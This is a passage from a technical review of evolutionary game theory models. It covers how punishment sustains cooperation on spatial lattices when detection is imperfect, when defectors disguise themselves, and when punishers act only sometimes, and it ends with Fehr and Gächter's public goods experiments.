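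Other failures change the average payoffs. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the relevant point is (c, qf), which is (0.2, 0.325) in the example with r = 3.8.

The diagram does not include a watching fee. If there are no plain cooperators, one can treat a fee of w per group as part of the cost of contributing and divide every payoff by 1 + w. A fee of 0.1 then reduces r from 3.8 to 3.45, and reduces the fine, the cost of punishing and K in the same proportion. This doesn't work when plain cooperators are present, because they do not pay the fee.

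False accusations hurt punishers most where they are most densely clustered. If punishers mistake a contributor for a defector with probability e, a punisher beside a lone defector loses 4.5e(f + c) in undeserved fines and the costs of punishing contributors, compared with 3.25e(f + c) at a straight border. At r = 3.8 and c = 0.1, if every defector is caught, increasing e from 0 to 0.1 raises the fine punishers need to outperform a lone defector from 0.55 to 0.62.

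Finally, the rule requires that all defectors are equally easy to catch. Suppose that punishers always catch half of them and never catch the rest, and that players who copy a defector also copy its ability to hide. The average detection probability starts at 0.5 but falls as hidden defectors replace the visible ones. Once only hidden defectors remain, punishers fine nobody and have no punishment costs, so the grid behaves as it would without punishment, however large the fine.

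## Simulations in which defectors can hide

Cui and Wu simulated a lattice on which some defectors are harder to catch than others. In their model, defectors who punish often escape fines, unlike those in the simulations by Helbing and colleagues.

### Punishing defectors who escape

Players occupy a square lattice at least 200 sites wide and play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their four neighbours. Two contributors earn 1 each, a defector earns b (between 1 and 2) from a contributor, and all other outcomes give 0. A player facing a defector therefore earns 0 whether it contributes or defects, which makes the dilemma milder than usual. Each player also plays against itself, which gives contributors an extra 1 and defectors nothing. Cui and Wu added this rule because without it, plain cooperators, punishers and punishing defectors did not persist together, and punishing defectors helped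 cooperation less.

After the games, every punisher, whether it contributes or not, targets one neighbour who did not contribute. A targeted ordinary defector is always fined, while a targeted punishing defector is fined with probability q. Each fine takes f from the target and costs the punisher c. In the paper, c is α, f is β and q is γ. Because a punisher fines at most one neighbour per round, f and c apply in full. A punisher that earned c or less from its games does not punish, so a punishing defector surrounded by defectors never fines anyone.

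A punisher that fails to identify its target does not try another one, so punishing defectors also protect the ordinary defectors beside them. If a punisher has two punishing defectors and two ordinary defectors as neighbours and q is 0.2, it imposes 0.6f per round on average, instead of f.

Players then copy their neighbours, with the low noise and 1% rate of random switching described earlier. Cui and Wu averaged their results over 20 to 50 runs of at least 10,000 steps.

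### The two dividing lines

Cui and Wu compare strategies in pairs to explain which ones survive. Both of their main conditions follow from a simple case in which each player has one partner of each of the two strategies.

Take a contributing punisher and an ordinary defector. The punisher earns 1 from its punisher partner and pays c to fine its defector partner, which leaves 1 − c. The defector earns b from the punisher, loses f to it, and earns nothing from the other defector. Punishers do better if

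f > b − 1 + c.

Now take a punishing defector and an ordinary one. The ordinary defector loses f to its punishing partner. The punishing defector pays c to fine its ordinary partner. It and its punishing partner also catch each other with probability q, which costs it q(f + c) on average. Punishing defectors do better if f > c + q(f + c), or

f > c(1 + q)/(1 − q).

Punishing defectors beat ordinary ones only when q is below (f − c)/(f + c), so the fine f must exceed 1.5c at q = 0.2 and 9c at q = 0.8. With f = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the limit on q is 0.5.

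Punishing defectors have an advantage only because they are harder to catch than ordinary defectors. If punishers identified both with probability q, an ordinary defector would lose qf and a punishing defector would lose qc + q(f + c), which is always more.

Cui and Wu also adjusted the payoffs for the lattice, using a method that Ohtsuki and Nowak developed for populations in which payoffs barely affect copying. The adjustment leaves both conditions unchanged but alters when rare players can spread. Rare punishers never spread among defectors in a well-mixed population, but in the lattice equations they do if f > b − 1 + 3c. With b = 1.6 and c = 0.3, rare punishers spread if the fine exceeds 1.5, rare defectors spread if it is below 0.7, and the two strategies are evenly matched at 0.9.

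### Why poor detection can help punishers

Cui and Wu mapped the surviving strategies over a range of fines and costs for two settings, b = 1.6 with q = 0.2 and b = 1.4 with q = 0.8.

At q = 0.2, the outcome depends mainly on whether the fine exceeds 1.5c. With a smaller fine, ordinary defectors displace punishing defectors, and plain cooperators displace contributing punishers because they avoid the cost of fining. With a larger fine, ordinary defectors nearly vanish, contributing punishers and punishing defectors persist together, and some plain cooperators survive beside the punishers.

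Punishing defectors help contributing punishers by driving out ordinary defectors. With b = 1.6 and c = 0.3, contributing punishers need a fine above 0.9 to beat ordinary defectors, while punishing defectors need only 0.45. At fines between these values, punishing defectors remove ordinary defectors that contributing punishers could not have beaten.

Contributing punishers and punishing defectors can coexist because each does well when surrounded by the other. A contributing punisher among punishing defectors earns 0 per game, the same as if it defected, and avoids the fines that the defectors impose on one another. A punishing defector among contributing punishers earns b − 1 more per game than they do and loses only qf when one of them picks it. With b = 1.6, f = 0.9 and q = 0.2, it gains 0.6 per game and loses 0.18 when picked. Punishers survive here, but many of their neighbours contribute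 nothing.

Defectors that punish also hold back plain cooperators. On a lattice, fining a neighbour lowers the punisher's payoff but also weakens a competitor for the same sites. The lattice-adjusted payoffs imply that, when any defectors are present, punishers gain on plain cooperators if f exceeds 3c. The gain is only q times as large when the defectors also punish, because punishers fine them less often. But these defectors do not die out, so plain cooperators remain at a disadvantage.

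At q = 0.8, punishing defectors are detected almost as often as ordinary ones and also bear the cost of punishing, so they disappear for most values of the fine and the cost. The outcome then depends on whether contributing punishers can beat ordinary defectors on their own. If f is below b − 1 + c, they cannot, and plain cooperators also outcompete them, so the second-order problem remains. If f is above b − 1 + c, ordinary defectors vanish, leaving a mixture of punishers and plain cooperators. Punishers identify ordinary defectors at every q, so raising q only removes the punishing defectors that compete with contributing punishers.

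The two maps differ in b as well as q, so the difference between them is not due to detection alone. Cui and Wu also varied b with the cost fixed at c = 0.6 and the fine at f = 0.4. At both values of q, plain cooperators did best at an intermediate b. When b was close to 1, defectors could hardly survive, and plain cooperators shared the grid with punishers. Near b = 4/3, a defector with three contributing neighbours earned as much as a contributor with one defecting neighbour, so isolated defectors persisted. Punishers then spent 0.6 to fine a defector 0.4 and lost ground to plain cooperators. As b approached 2, contributors died out.

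With c = 0.3, f = 0.9 and q = 0.2, contributing punishers were most common near b = 1.5. At b = 1.5, punishing defectors with three contributing neighbours could spread, since they earned 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 while a contributor touching one defector earned 4. Punishing defectors in larger clusters, with two contributing neighbours, earned only 2.7, so they could not take over. In snapshots at b = 1.48, patches of plain cooperators lay next to patches of punishers, which protected the plain cooperators from punishing defectors.

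### Pair approximation

Cui and Wu also used pair approximation to calculate the strategies' shares without simulating a grid. The simplest equations track only how common each strategy is, as if players met at random. Pair approximation also tracks how often each combination of two strategies occurs in neighbouring sites. For example, if 40% of players are punishers and both players are punishers in 30% of neighbouring pairs, a punisher's neighbour is a punisher with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, instead of 0.4 with random meeting.

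Four strategies form ten possible pairs. Since the pair frequencies add up to 1, the method needs equations for only nine of them. It calculates the probability of each possible neighbourhood by treating a player's neighbours as independent of one another, given that player's strategy. In the example, all four neighbours of a punisher are punishers with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The payoffs in each neighbourhood determine the probability that a player copies a neighbour, and each change of strategy alters the frequencies of the pairs that player belongs to. Repeating these steps gives each strategy's share over time. To calculate fines, Cui and Wu divided f by the average number of non-contributing neighbours a punisher has.

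The calculated shares agreed closely with the simulated ones, both over time and at the end, and the method also reproduced the values of b at which strategies died out. The method was least accurate for plain cooperators and punishers, which gather in patches that pairs cannot describe. The random switching probably helped, because frequent switching breaks up large patches. The method would be harder to justify for the public goods game on the lattice, where a player's payoff depends on players two steps away.

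### Defectors who pay for a disguise

In Cui and Wu's model, a defector can hide only if it also bears the cost of punishing. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, instead let defectors disguise themselves at a cost. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with defectors they recognise, and nobody is fined.

The game is again a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with K = 0.1. Each player earns 1 under mutual cooperation and 0 under mutual defection. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 1 + δ, and the cooperator earns −δ, where δ is the strength of the dilemma. The paper calls this parameter r, but it is not the synergy factor. Cooperators recognise an ordinary defector with probability q, in which case both players earn 0. They never recognise disguised defectors, whose payoff is reduced by m in every game, including games against other defectors.

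A lone ordinary defector in a well-mixed population of cooperators earns (1 − q)(1 + δ) per game, compared with 1 for each cooperator. Defectors therefore beat cooperators if q is below δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.23 for δ = 0.3. Above that value, and without disguised defectors, the outcome depends on the starting shares. The payoffs imply that cooperators win only if their starting share exceeds (1 − q)δ/q, which is 83% at q = 0.2664.

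Cooperators start on only a third of the lattice sites, but with δ = 0.3 they take over the whole lattice if q exceeds 0.2664 and disguise costs more than 0.401. In a narrow band of q just below 0.2664, clusters of cooperators coexist with ordinary defectors. At lower values, only defectors remain.

Disguised defectors can spread at a higher cost m on the lattice than in a well-mixed population, where they beat cooperators only if m is below δ, which is 0.3 here. On the lattice, a lone disguised defector among cooperators earns 4(1.3 − m), or 3.8 at m = 0.35. Each cooperator next to it earns 2.7 because it is exploited once, so the defector spreads locally even though cooperators farther away earn 4.

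| Cost of disguise m | Survivors as recognition q rises from 0 to 1, with δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | ordinary defectors; then cooperators and ordinary defectors; then all three |
| 0.31 | the same, then cooperators and disguised defectors |
| above 0.401 | ordinary defectors; then cooperators and ordinary defectors; then cooperators |

At m = 0.2, better recognition barely increases the share of cooperators once all three strategies are present. Cooperators beat ordinary defectors by refusing them, ordinary defectors beat disguised ones because they save the cost of disguise, and disguised defectors beat cooperators by fooling them. Better recognition helps cooperators take sites from ordinary defectors. With fewer ordinary defectors to hold them back, disguised defectors become more common and take more sites from cooperators, which roughly cancels the gain.

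For the same reason, a costlier disguise can make disguised defectors more common. With perfect recognition, raising the cost m from a low value reduced the share of ordinary defectors, which live off the disguised ones, while the share of disguised defectors grew. A higher cost reduced the number of disguised defectors only after ordinary defectors had died out.

In a stronger dilemma, with δ = 0.7, better recognition can harm cooperators. Without disguised defectors, ordinary defectors took over if q was below 0.5231, and cooperators took over above it. With disguised defectors present, cooperators took over at intermediate values of q, but both types of defector survived at higher values. At intermediate values, ordinary defectors were still strong enough to eliminate the disguised ones, and cooperators then eliminated the ordinary defectors. Szolnoki and Perc used grids of up to 6,000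 sites a side and report that other imitation rules and random networks gave similar results.

Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, tested the explanation by making one strategy at a time slower to switch, on a 3,000 × 3,000 grid with q = 0.8 and δ = 0.3. When cooperators were slower, disguised defectors gained most. When disguised defectors were slower, ordinary defectors gained. In each case, the strategy that preys on the slower one benefited, as long as all three persisted.

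Recognising a defector does not lower a cooperator's payoff in this game and saves it δ each time, so cooperators have no reason to leave recognition to others. Szolnoki and Chen also studied a version in which informed cooperators give up a payoff of 0.3 to recognise every defector and refuse to cooperate with it. These cooperators beat ordinary defectors but lose to plain cooperators, who keep the 0.3 and in turn lose to defectors. Informed cooperators therefore survive in a cycle with the other two strategies, much as pool punishers can.

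### Disguise against fines

If punishers fined ordinary defectors instead of refusing to cooperate with them, disguise would become more attractive as detection improved. Suppose a defector in the public goods game can pay m per group to escape all fines. An ordinary defector among punishers expects to lose qf per group, so disguise is worthwhile if m is below qf.

Rescaling the payoffs roughly predicts what would happen on the lattice. Punishers cannot see disguised defectors, so a contest between the two is a game without punishment in which defectors pay m for their disguise. Adding m to every payoff and dividing by 1 − m turns it into the standard game with a synergy factor of r/(1 − m) and slightly higher noise. The standard game's thresholds without punishment are 3.74 and 5.49, so at r = 3.5 punishers would die out if m were below about 0.06, coexist with disguised defectors up to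 about 0.36, and eliminate them above that. Neither the fine nor the chance of catching ordinary defectors affects these limits. The calculation leaves out ordinary defectors, which could hold back the disguised ones as they do in Szolnoki and Perc's cycle.

### Paying for a better chance of success

Punishers can also spend more on monitoring. *The Influence of Fine Distribution and Compensation on Cooperation in Public Goods Game* (2024) links the chance of a successful fine to a watching fee w through the formula

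q = 1 − e^(−5w),

so each increase in the fee adds less than the one before. A fee of 0.1 gives a 39% chance, 0.2 gives 63% and 0.4 gives 86%. The simulations use the public goods game on a square lattice with r = 3 and K = 0.5.

All the punishers in this model are themselves defectors. They pay the fee in every group, even if there is no one to fine, and they never fine one another. The other players, both cooperators and defectors, do not punish. The table shows how the outcome changed with the fee at a fixed fine.

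| Watching fee w | Chance of success q | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | below 0.63 | punishing defectors |
| 0.2 to 0.26 | 0.63 to 0.73 | mostly punishing defectors, with some cooperators |
| 0.26 to 0.4 | 0.73 to 0.86 | mostly cooperators, with some punishing defectors |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.86 to 0.95 | all three strategies |
| above 0.6 | above 0.95 | ordinary defectors |

Cooperation peaked at a fee of about 0.38. Better detection probably explains little of the rise towards that peak, because punishing defectors had already eliminated ordinary defectors at lower fees. A higher fee also makes punishing defectors less competitive with cooperators. Within a group, the net cost of contributing is 0.4 at r = 3, while a punishing defector pays the fee w, so contributing costs less once w exceeds 0.4. On the lattice, clustering lets cooperators survive from a fee of 0.2. No fine produced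 cooperation at fees below about 0.2 because a heavier fine hurts ordinary defectors, whereas the cooperators were losing to punishing defectors.

Detection is best at the highest fees, but cooperators do worst there. Defectors who punish can no longer sustain the fee for monitoring, and without them ordinary defectors displace the cooperators.

In an extended version, punishing defectors compensate cooperators when a fine fails and keep part of the fine when it succeeds. Cooperators then survived at fees from 0.12 to about 0.84, instead of 0.2 to 0.6. Compensation helped at low fees, where most failures occur, and keeping part of the fines helped at high fees. The simulations did not vary the formula linking the fee to detection and included no punishers who contribute, so they do not show whether the second-order problem would get worse if contributing punishers also had to pay for better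 detection.

### Players who lie about their last move

*The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) lets players lie about their last move. Players on a 40 × 40 lattice use tit-for-tat, repeating the last move a neighbour reports having made. Each player reports truthfully with some probability, which its offspring inherit with occasional small changes. After each round, a copy of a neighbour replaces each player, and higher-scoring neighbours are more likely to be copied.

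Populations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ended up in one of two states. If players started by telling the truth at least 75% of the time, the grid filled with cooperators who almost always told the truth. If they started below about 70%, it filled with defectors who almost always lied. The truthful populations averaged 24 points per player and the lying ones 20.

A lie makes defection look like cooperation and cooperation look like defection. A truth-telling rate of 0.75 therefore means q = 0.75 and e = 0.25. The difference between them determines the deterrent effect of fines, and here it is 0.5. Hartvigsen's players retaliate by defecting and cannot impose fines, so the threshold does not carry over to punishment. The threshold also depends little on the lattice, since whether players faced their neighbours or randomly chosen opponents mattered least of the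 five factors that Hartvigsen tested.

### Combinations that nobody appears to have simulated

*Discipline and punishment in panoptical public goods games* (Botta, Blanco and Schaerer, 2024) describes perfect monitoring as a recurring assumption in research on punishment. In its own model, a random share of defectors are fined, but a central authority imposes the fines and the population is well mixed.

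Recent spatial models with random punishment mostly vary whether players punish rather than what they notice. In *Probability Punishment in Spatial Optional Public Goods Games*, Delpino, Botta and Schaerer (2026) make each cooperator a punisher with a fixed probability. In *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference solves the problem of antisocial punishment*, Ohdaira (2026) ties the chance of punishing to the difference in payoffs.

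| Missing simulation | Closest existing one |
|---|---|
| Contributing punishers who miss all defectors equally often, alongside plain cooperators | Cui and Wu, where only punishing defectors escape |
| Contributing punishers who pay for failed attempts or for better detection | the 2024 study of watching fees, where all punishers are defectors |
| Fines on contributors mistaken for defectors | Hartvigsen, where players can lie but not fine |
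| Disguised defectors who face fines | Szolnoki and Perc, where cooperators refuse to cooperate |
| Punishers who all miss the same defection | none |

A small change to Cui and Wu's model, letting punishers miss ordinary defectors as well, would fill the first gap. If punishers identified each defector with probability q, punishing defectors would lose their advantage over ordinary ones, and contributing punishers would beat ordinary defectors only if q(f − c) > b − 1. With b = 1.4, f = 0.9 and c = 0.3, contributing punishers would have to identify more than two-thirds of ordinary defectors to beat them.

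## Simulations in which punishers act only sometimes or choose their targets

A defector can also escape a fine because a contributor sees the defection but chooses not to punish it. As in the model by Quan and colleagues, average payoffs are then the same as when defection goes undetected, if punishers pay only for the fines they impose.

In other cases the costs differ, because a punisher who misses a defector may still have paid to look for it, while one who deliberately spares a defector saves the punishment cost. Punishers can also choose not to fine a defector when fining is expensive or someone else will do it, but they cannot choose which defectors they fail to detect. Willingness to punish is part of a player's strategy, so imitation can make it spread or die out.

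### Taking turns

In the 2014 model by Chen and colleagues, each contributor punishes with probability p, and a new random draw determines who punishes in each group and round. One punisher is enough to impose the full fine F on every defector in the group. The punishers split a cost equal to the sum of the fines, so a single punisher facing four defectors pays 4F. All contributors have the same p, so none can permanently leave punishment to others.

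Each act of punishment lowers the contributor's payoff by exactly as much as the defector's, so in a well-mixed population punishment helps contributors only if they outnumber defectors. At r = 4, F = 2 and p = 0.5, contributors take over if they start above about 54% of the population and die out if they start below it.

On the lattice at r = 4 and F = 2, small clusters of contributors survived amid widespread defection when nobody punished, and defectors took over completely when everybody punished. At p = 0.5, the defectors died out. In simulations at r = 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2, cooperation also rose and then fell as either p or the fine increased.

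The reason lies at the borders between clusters. The table gives a contributor's average payoff lead over a neighbouring defector in three positions, calculated from the model at r = 4 and F = 2.

| Contributor's position | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside a lone defector | −2.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| on a straight border | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| at the corner of a cluster | 1.4 | −5.0 | −10.9 |

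Without punishment, single defectors spread inside clusters of contributors. Punishing with probability one half stops them almost as well as certain punishment, because at least one of a group's four contributors punishes 15 times out of 16. Constant punishment fails at the corner of a cluster. A contributor there belongs to two groups in which everyone else is a defector, and if it always punishes, it loses 8F in those two groups alone. At p = 0.5 it punishes in neither group a quarter of the time, and its payoff then exceeds its neighbour's by about 2, so it can spread.

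Chen and colleagues counted which players took over which sites, and the counts fit this explanation. At p = 0.5, contributors who were not punishing in most of their groups took over most of the sites that defectors lost. These contributors could win only near others who were punishing.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the players had to take turns punishing. They placed a stripe of plain cooperators and punishers between defectors, at r = 3.6 and F = 1, and let players change roles only by imitation. The plain cooperators next to punishers advanced at first, but this took them away from the punishers, and they cannot survive at this r without punishment. Random copying also sorted the two strategies into separate patches, where the punishers had to bear the whole cost of punishment, and the defectors won. The defectors lost when contributors switched roles at random or swapped them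 after every round.

In the simulations by Helbing and colleagues, sorting into patches lets punishers survive because they do better against defectors than plain cooperators do. In this example, punishers and plain cooperators each lose to defectors when facing them alone, so both die out when they separate.

Missed detection could have the same effect as taking turns. Suppose every contributor tries to punish but notices each defector only with probability q, and those who notice split the cost of the fine. Average payoffs are then the same as with p = q. At r = 4 and F = 2, contributors who notice half the defectors should therefore eliminate them, while contributors who notice every defector lose the grid to them. This requires each contributor's mistakes to be independent of their earlier mistakes and of other contributors' mistakes. Contributors who were always poor observers would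 be like players with fixed roles, and if everyone missed the same defection, contributors would not be taking turns.

### When willingness to punish varies or evolves

In a 2015 follow-up, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when some contributors punish less often than others. They divided contributors into six classes that punish with probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and players could copy a neighbour's class. At r = 3.5, a fine of 0.42 let the two most active classes beat defectors on their own. The class that punished 60% of the time lost to defectors on its own but survived when the most active class was also present, because it lost ground so slowly that the active punishers eliminated the defectors before it died out. The 40% class lost ground too quickly to survive this way.

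At heavier fines, even contributors who never punished kept a considerable share of the grid. This did not let defectors return, and contributors took over completely at every fine of 0.42 or more. At r = 4, where plain cooperators can coexist with defectors, a small fine of about 0.2 allowed only contributors who punished 60% of the time to survive alongside the defectors.

Each class in this model has a fixed probability of punishing, so a player can change its probability only by joining another class. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, let the probability itself evolve. Each of 1,024 individuals carried one gene for its probability of contributing and another for its probability of punishing. They played in groups of five in a well-mixed population, with f = 0.8 and c = 0.2, and each punisher paid for the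 fines it imposed. In 2% of cases, an offspring received a random new value for a gene.

At r = 3, the population evolved to defect without punishing. At r = 4, players contributed about 70% of the time and punished about 20% of the time. At r = 5, nearly everyone contributed, and the average probability of punishing was about 40%. At every fine and cost, this average never rose above one half, the value that random mutation alone would produce. Once defectors had almost disappeared, punishers and plain cooperators earned the same, so selection no longer acted on the probability of punishing.

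The equations behind the simulations give the same threshold z* as the well-mixed analysis above, with q replaced by the probability of punishing. When Hintze and Adami held this probability fixed at p, contributors became the majority at about r = 5 − 4p, as the condition pf > d predicts. When the probability evolves, it drifts after defectors have gone, and if it drifts too low, defectors return. The outcome also depends on the population's history. When Hintze and Adami slowly lowered r, cooperation lasted until r reached about 4.15, but when they raised r from a low value, defection persisted well above 4.15.

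Punishing less may help punishers survive without reducing defection. Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, simulated a lattice of criminals, ordinary people and punishers. Punishers bore a cost in every encounter, even with innocent players, and earned a reward for each criminal. Adding punishers who bore a third or two-thirds of the full cost, and punished and earned in proportion, made it harder for ordinary people to free-ride. Over most of the simulated range, however, there were at least as many criminals as when all punishers made the full effort.

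### Punishers who respond to their surroundings

Punishers may also fine less where fining is costly, instead of punishing at random. In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013), conditional punishers adjust their fines to the number of punishers in their group. A conditional punisher imposes a quarter of the normal fine, at a quarter of the normal cost, when its group contains no other punisher, and the full fine when there are three others. These players competed with unconditional punishers, cooperators who do not punish, and defectors on the usual lattice.

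The rule reduces punishers' costs most at the border with defectors. On a straight front, punishing costs a conditional punisher c in total and an unconditional one 1.75c, while the defector opposite loses about 1.19f instead of 1.75f. Conditional punishers therefore hold a straight border better when c is more than three-quarters of f. The simulations showed a similar pattern. At r = 3.8, unconditional punishers could not survive if the cost exceeded about 0.56. When the cost was low, they displaced the conditional punishers because heavier fines then mattered more than lower costs.

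Conditional punishers also left narrow cracks of defectors inside their territory. These cracks made it hard for defectors to advance further, because each new defector reduced the contributions that its neighbours depended on. At r = 3.5, f = 0.58 and c = 0.9, a block of unconditional punishers stayed free of defectors but shrank until it vanished, while a block of conditional punishers grew despite the cracks.

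*Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2012) models adaptive punishers, who respond to recent losses. All players start as plain cooperators or defectors. Whenever a defector takes over a contributor's site, the remaining contributors in that contributor's groups each raise their fine by one step. If defectors make no progress, the fines fall by one step every second round. Punishers therefore exist only at the borders with defectors, and punishment stops once defectors are gone.

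With the cost of punishing equal to the fine, r = 2.8 and a large step, adaptive punishers straightened a ragged border and eliminated defectors. Punishers with a constant fine of the same size lost the whole grid, even without plain cooperators to compete with. But at this cost, contributors still died out below r = 2.48, however large the step. When the cost was twice the fine, they needed r above 3.74 to survive, the same as without punishment, and at least 3.99 to eliminate defectors.

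In the model by Lee and colleagues, some punishers double both their fine and their cost in any group where at least half the members contribute. They compete with ordinary punishers, plain cooperators and defectors. For comparison, the researchers also simulated the reverse rule, in which punishers double both amounts in groups where most players defect.

The first rule eliminated defectors at fines 10–20% lower than under the reverse rule. At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 for each defector, defectors lost their dominance at a fine of 0.46 instead of 0.54. The paper presents this as a reduction in the fine needed under uniform punishment, but it includes no simulation of uniform punishment alone. The comparison is still informative, because under the reverse rule it was the ordinary punishers who defeated the defectors. Also, 0.46 is the basic fine, and punishers who double it impose 0.92 in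 the groups where it matters most.

Counting payments and fines along a straight border between punishers and defectors explains the advantage. Without doubling, a punisher at the front makes seven payments and the defector opposite receives seven fines. Doubling in mostly contributing groups raises these to ten payments and eleven fines, while the reverse rule gives eleven payments and ten fines. The advantage disappears when punishing costs too much. At r = 2.5, defectors won under both rules once the cost exceeded about 0.7 per defector.

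Poor detection would also undermine the doubling rule, since a missed defector looks like a contributor. If a lone punisher faced four defectors and missed each of them half the time, it would judge the group to be mostly cooperative in 11 cases out of 16, and so would double its fines when it should hold back.

*Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) has the last design, which changes whom punishers fine. Players have eight neighbours and play a prisoner's dilemma with each. Punishers fine defectors among the 16 players one step further away, rather than among their own neighbours. These defectors may be exploiting the punishers' neighbours.

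Indirect punishment worked better than fining neighbours, but only when both the fine and the cost were small. At a fine of 0.2 for each defector, it produced more cooperation than direct punishment if the cost was below 0.04, and full cooperation if the cost was below 0.02. Cooperation collapsed once the cost exceeded 0.1, compared with 0.15 for direct punishment. At a cost of 0.03, eliminating defectors took a fine of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for direct punishment. Indirect punishment lets more punishers fine each defector, but a small cluster of punishers also has more distant defectors to fine, so many of its fines don't fall on the defectors at its border.

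### Defectors who punish contributors

Antisocial punishers contribute nothing and fine players who contribute. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) places them on a lattice with plain cooperators, ordinary defectors and prosocial punishers, and gives both kinds of punishment the same fine and cost.

At r = 3.8, antisocial punishers had little effect and survived only in a tiny region where the cost of punishing was very low. At r = 3, where plain cooperators cannot survive, they did more harm, and punishers who faced only antisocial punishers died out at every combination of fine and cost.

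Punishers could still take over the grid when ordinary defectors were also present. Ordinary defectors do not bear the cost of fining contributors, so near a cluster of punishers they earn more than antisocial punishers. They form a thin layer around the cluster and spread outwards into the antisocial punishers' territory, while the punishers follow and replace them. In a test with f = 0.8 and c = 0.3, a large block of punishers without this layer shrank, while a small block surrounded by ordinary defectors grew until it covered the grid.

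The protection depends on antisocial punishment being costly. If the cost is low compared with the fine, ordinary defectors gain little by not punishing, and antisocial punishers win. At intermediate costs, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. If the cost is too high, the punishers lose to defectors. The effect can be missed on small grids, since punishers nearly died out early even with 640,000 players.

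### Fines that cross a divide

In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each player one of two labels, and contributors fine only defectors with the other label. They motivate this with examples such as managers and staff who can sanction each other but not their peers. The population is well mixed, and every contributor punishes.

When the two halves are equal in size and impose the same fine at the same cost, each contributor leaves half the defectors alone. Average payoffs are then the same as for punishers who catch half of all defectors and bear the cost only for those they catch. Full cooperation is stable if f/2 > d, and contributors need a starting share of (2d + c)/(f + c) to reach it, compared with (d + c)/(f + c) when they fine every defector.

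The paper nevertheless concludes, partly from a comparison of thresholds, that fines across the divide promote cooperation more effectively when fines and r are low. In one example, contributors who fine everyone impose 0.9 on each defector, those who fine across the divide impose 0.5, and both thresholds are 0.25 when r = 3.5. But the first threshold is a share of the whole population, while the second counts contributors in only one half, so contributors in the divided population would have to make up 50% of the total. A separate calculation for finite populations also found more cooperation in the divided population when the fine was small relative to the cost. This is plausible, because contributors who impose fewer such fines save more than they lose from weaker deterrence.

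Unequal enforcement does more harm. In simulations that started with 70% contributors at r = 3, cooperation survived when both sides fined each defector 0.4 at a cost of 0.2. It collapsed when one side's fine fell to 0.2, even though the other side's costs also fell. Defectors spread among the players who faced the weaker fine, which left fewer contributors to punish defectors on the other side. A population that detects defectors much better in one group than in another would face the same danger.

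### Where a caught defector matters most

If punishers cannot watch everyone, they must choose which groups to watch. The table compares groups where most members contribute with groups where most defect. For each, it shows how much a contributor's lead over a neighbouring defector grows when punishers go from catching nobody to catching everybody. It uses the standard lattice game, with a fine of f = 1 and payment per catch.

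| Contributor's position | Cost c | Mostly contributing groups | Mostly defecting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| beside a lone defector | 0.2 | 4.90 | no such groups |
| on a straight border | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| at the corner of a cluster | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| beside a lone defector | 0.8 | 4.60 | no such groups |
| on a straight border | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| at the corner of a cluster | 0.8 | −0.05 | −1.10 |

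Detection is most valuable against a defector surrounded by contributors, because four punishers fine it in each of its groups and each of them pays for only one fine per group. In a group with one punisher and four defectors, the punisher pays for four fines but each defector receives only one. If punishing is expensive, punishers on the border do better when they don't catch defectors in such groups.

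How much the border matters depends on r. At r = 3.8, contributors on a straight border already earn about 3.4 more than the defectors facing them without any fines, so punishers can concentrate on single defectors inside their clusters. At r = 2, contributors on the border earn 0.6 less than those defectors without punishment. With c = 0.2, punishers on the border earn 0.25 more than the defectors if they catch every defector in mostly contributing groups and none elsewhere. If they instead catch every defector in the other groups and none in the mostly contributing ones, each makes four catches instead of three but still earns 0.05 less than the defectors.

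## Laboratory experiments on punishing when others' behaviour is seen imperfectly

The punishers in the models follow fixed rules. In laboratory experiments, people playing for money decide whether to fine someone who may be innocent, and how to react to a fine they did not deserve.

### When everyone sees every contribution

Most of these experiments build on the design in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), which put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each period a player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so r = 1.6 and a contributor lost a net 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. "Partners" stayed in the same group, while "strangers" joined a new random group every period. Both played ten periods with punishment and ten without.

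When punishment was possible, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, but ten points for the same target cost 30. If three players contributed everything and the fourth nothing, the fourth earned 44 tokens instead of the 32 they would have earned by contributing everything too. One point from each of the others removed that advantage.

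| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players received more punishment points the further their contribution fell below the average of the others. Among partners, those contributing 14 to 20 tokens less than the others received 6.8 points on average. When partners who had kept some of their tokens were punished, they contributed more in the next period in 89% of cases.

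Punishment reduced earnings at first. An earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), reports that first-period earnings were about 40% lower than in the game without punishment. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth period on, but strangers did so only in the last two periods. By the end, the gain was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers.

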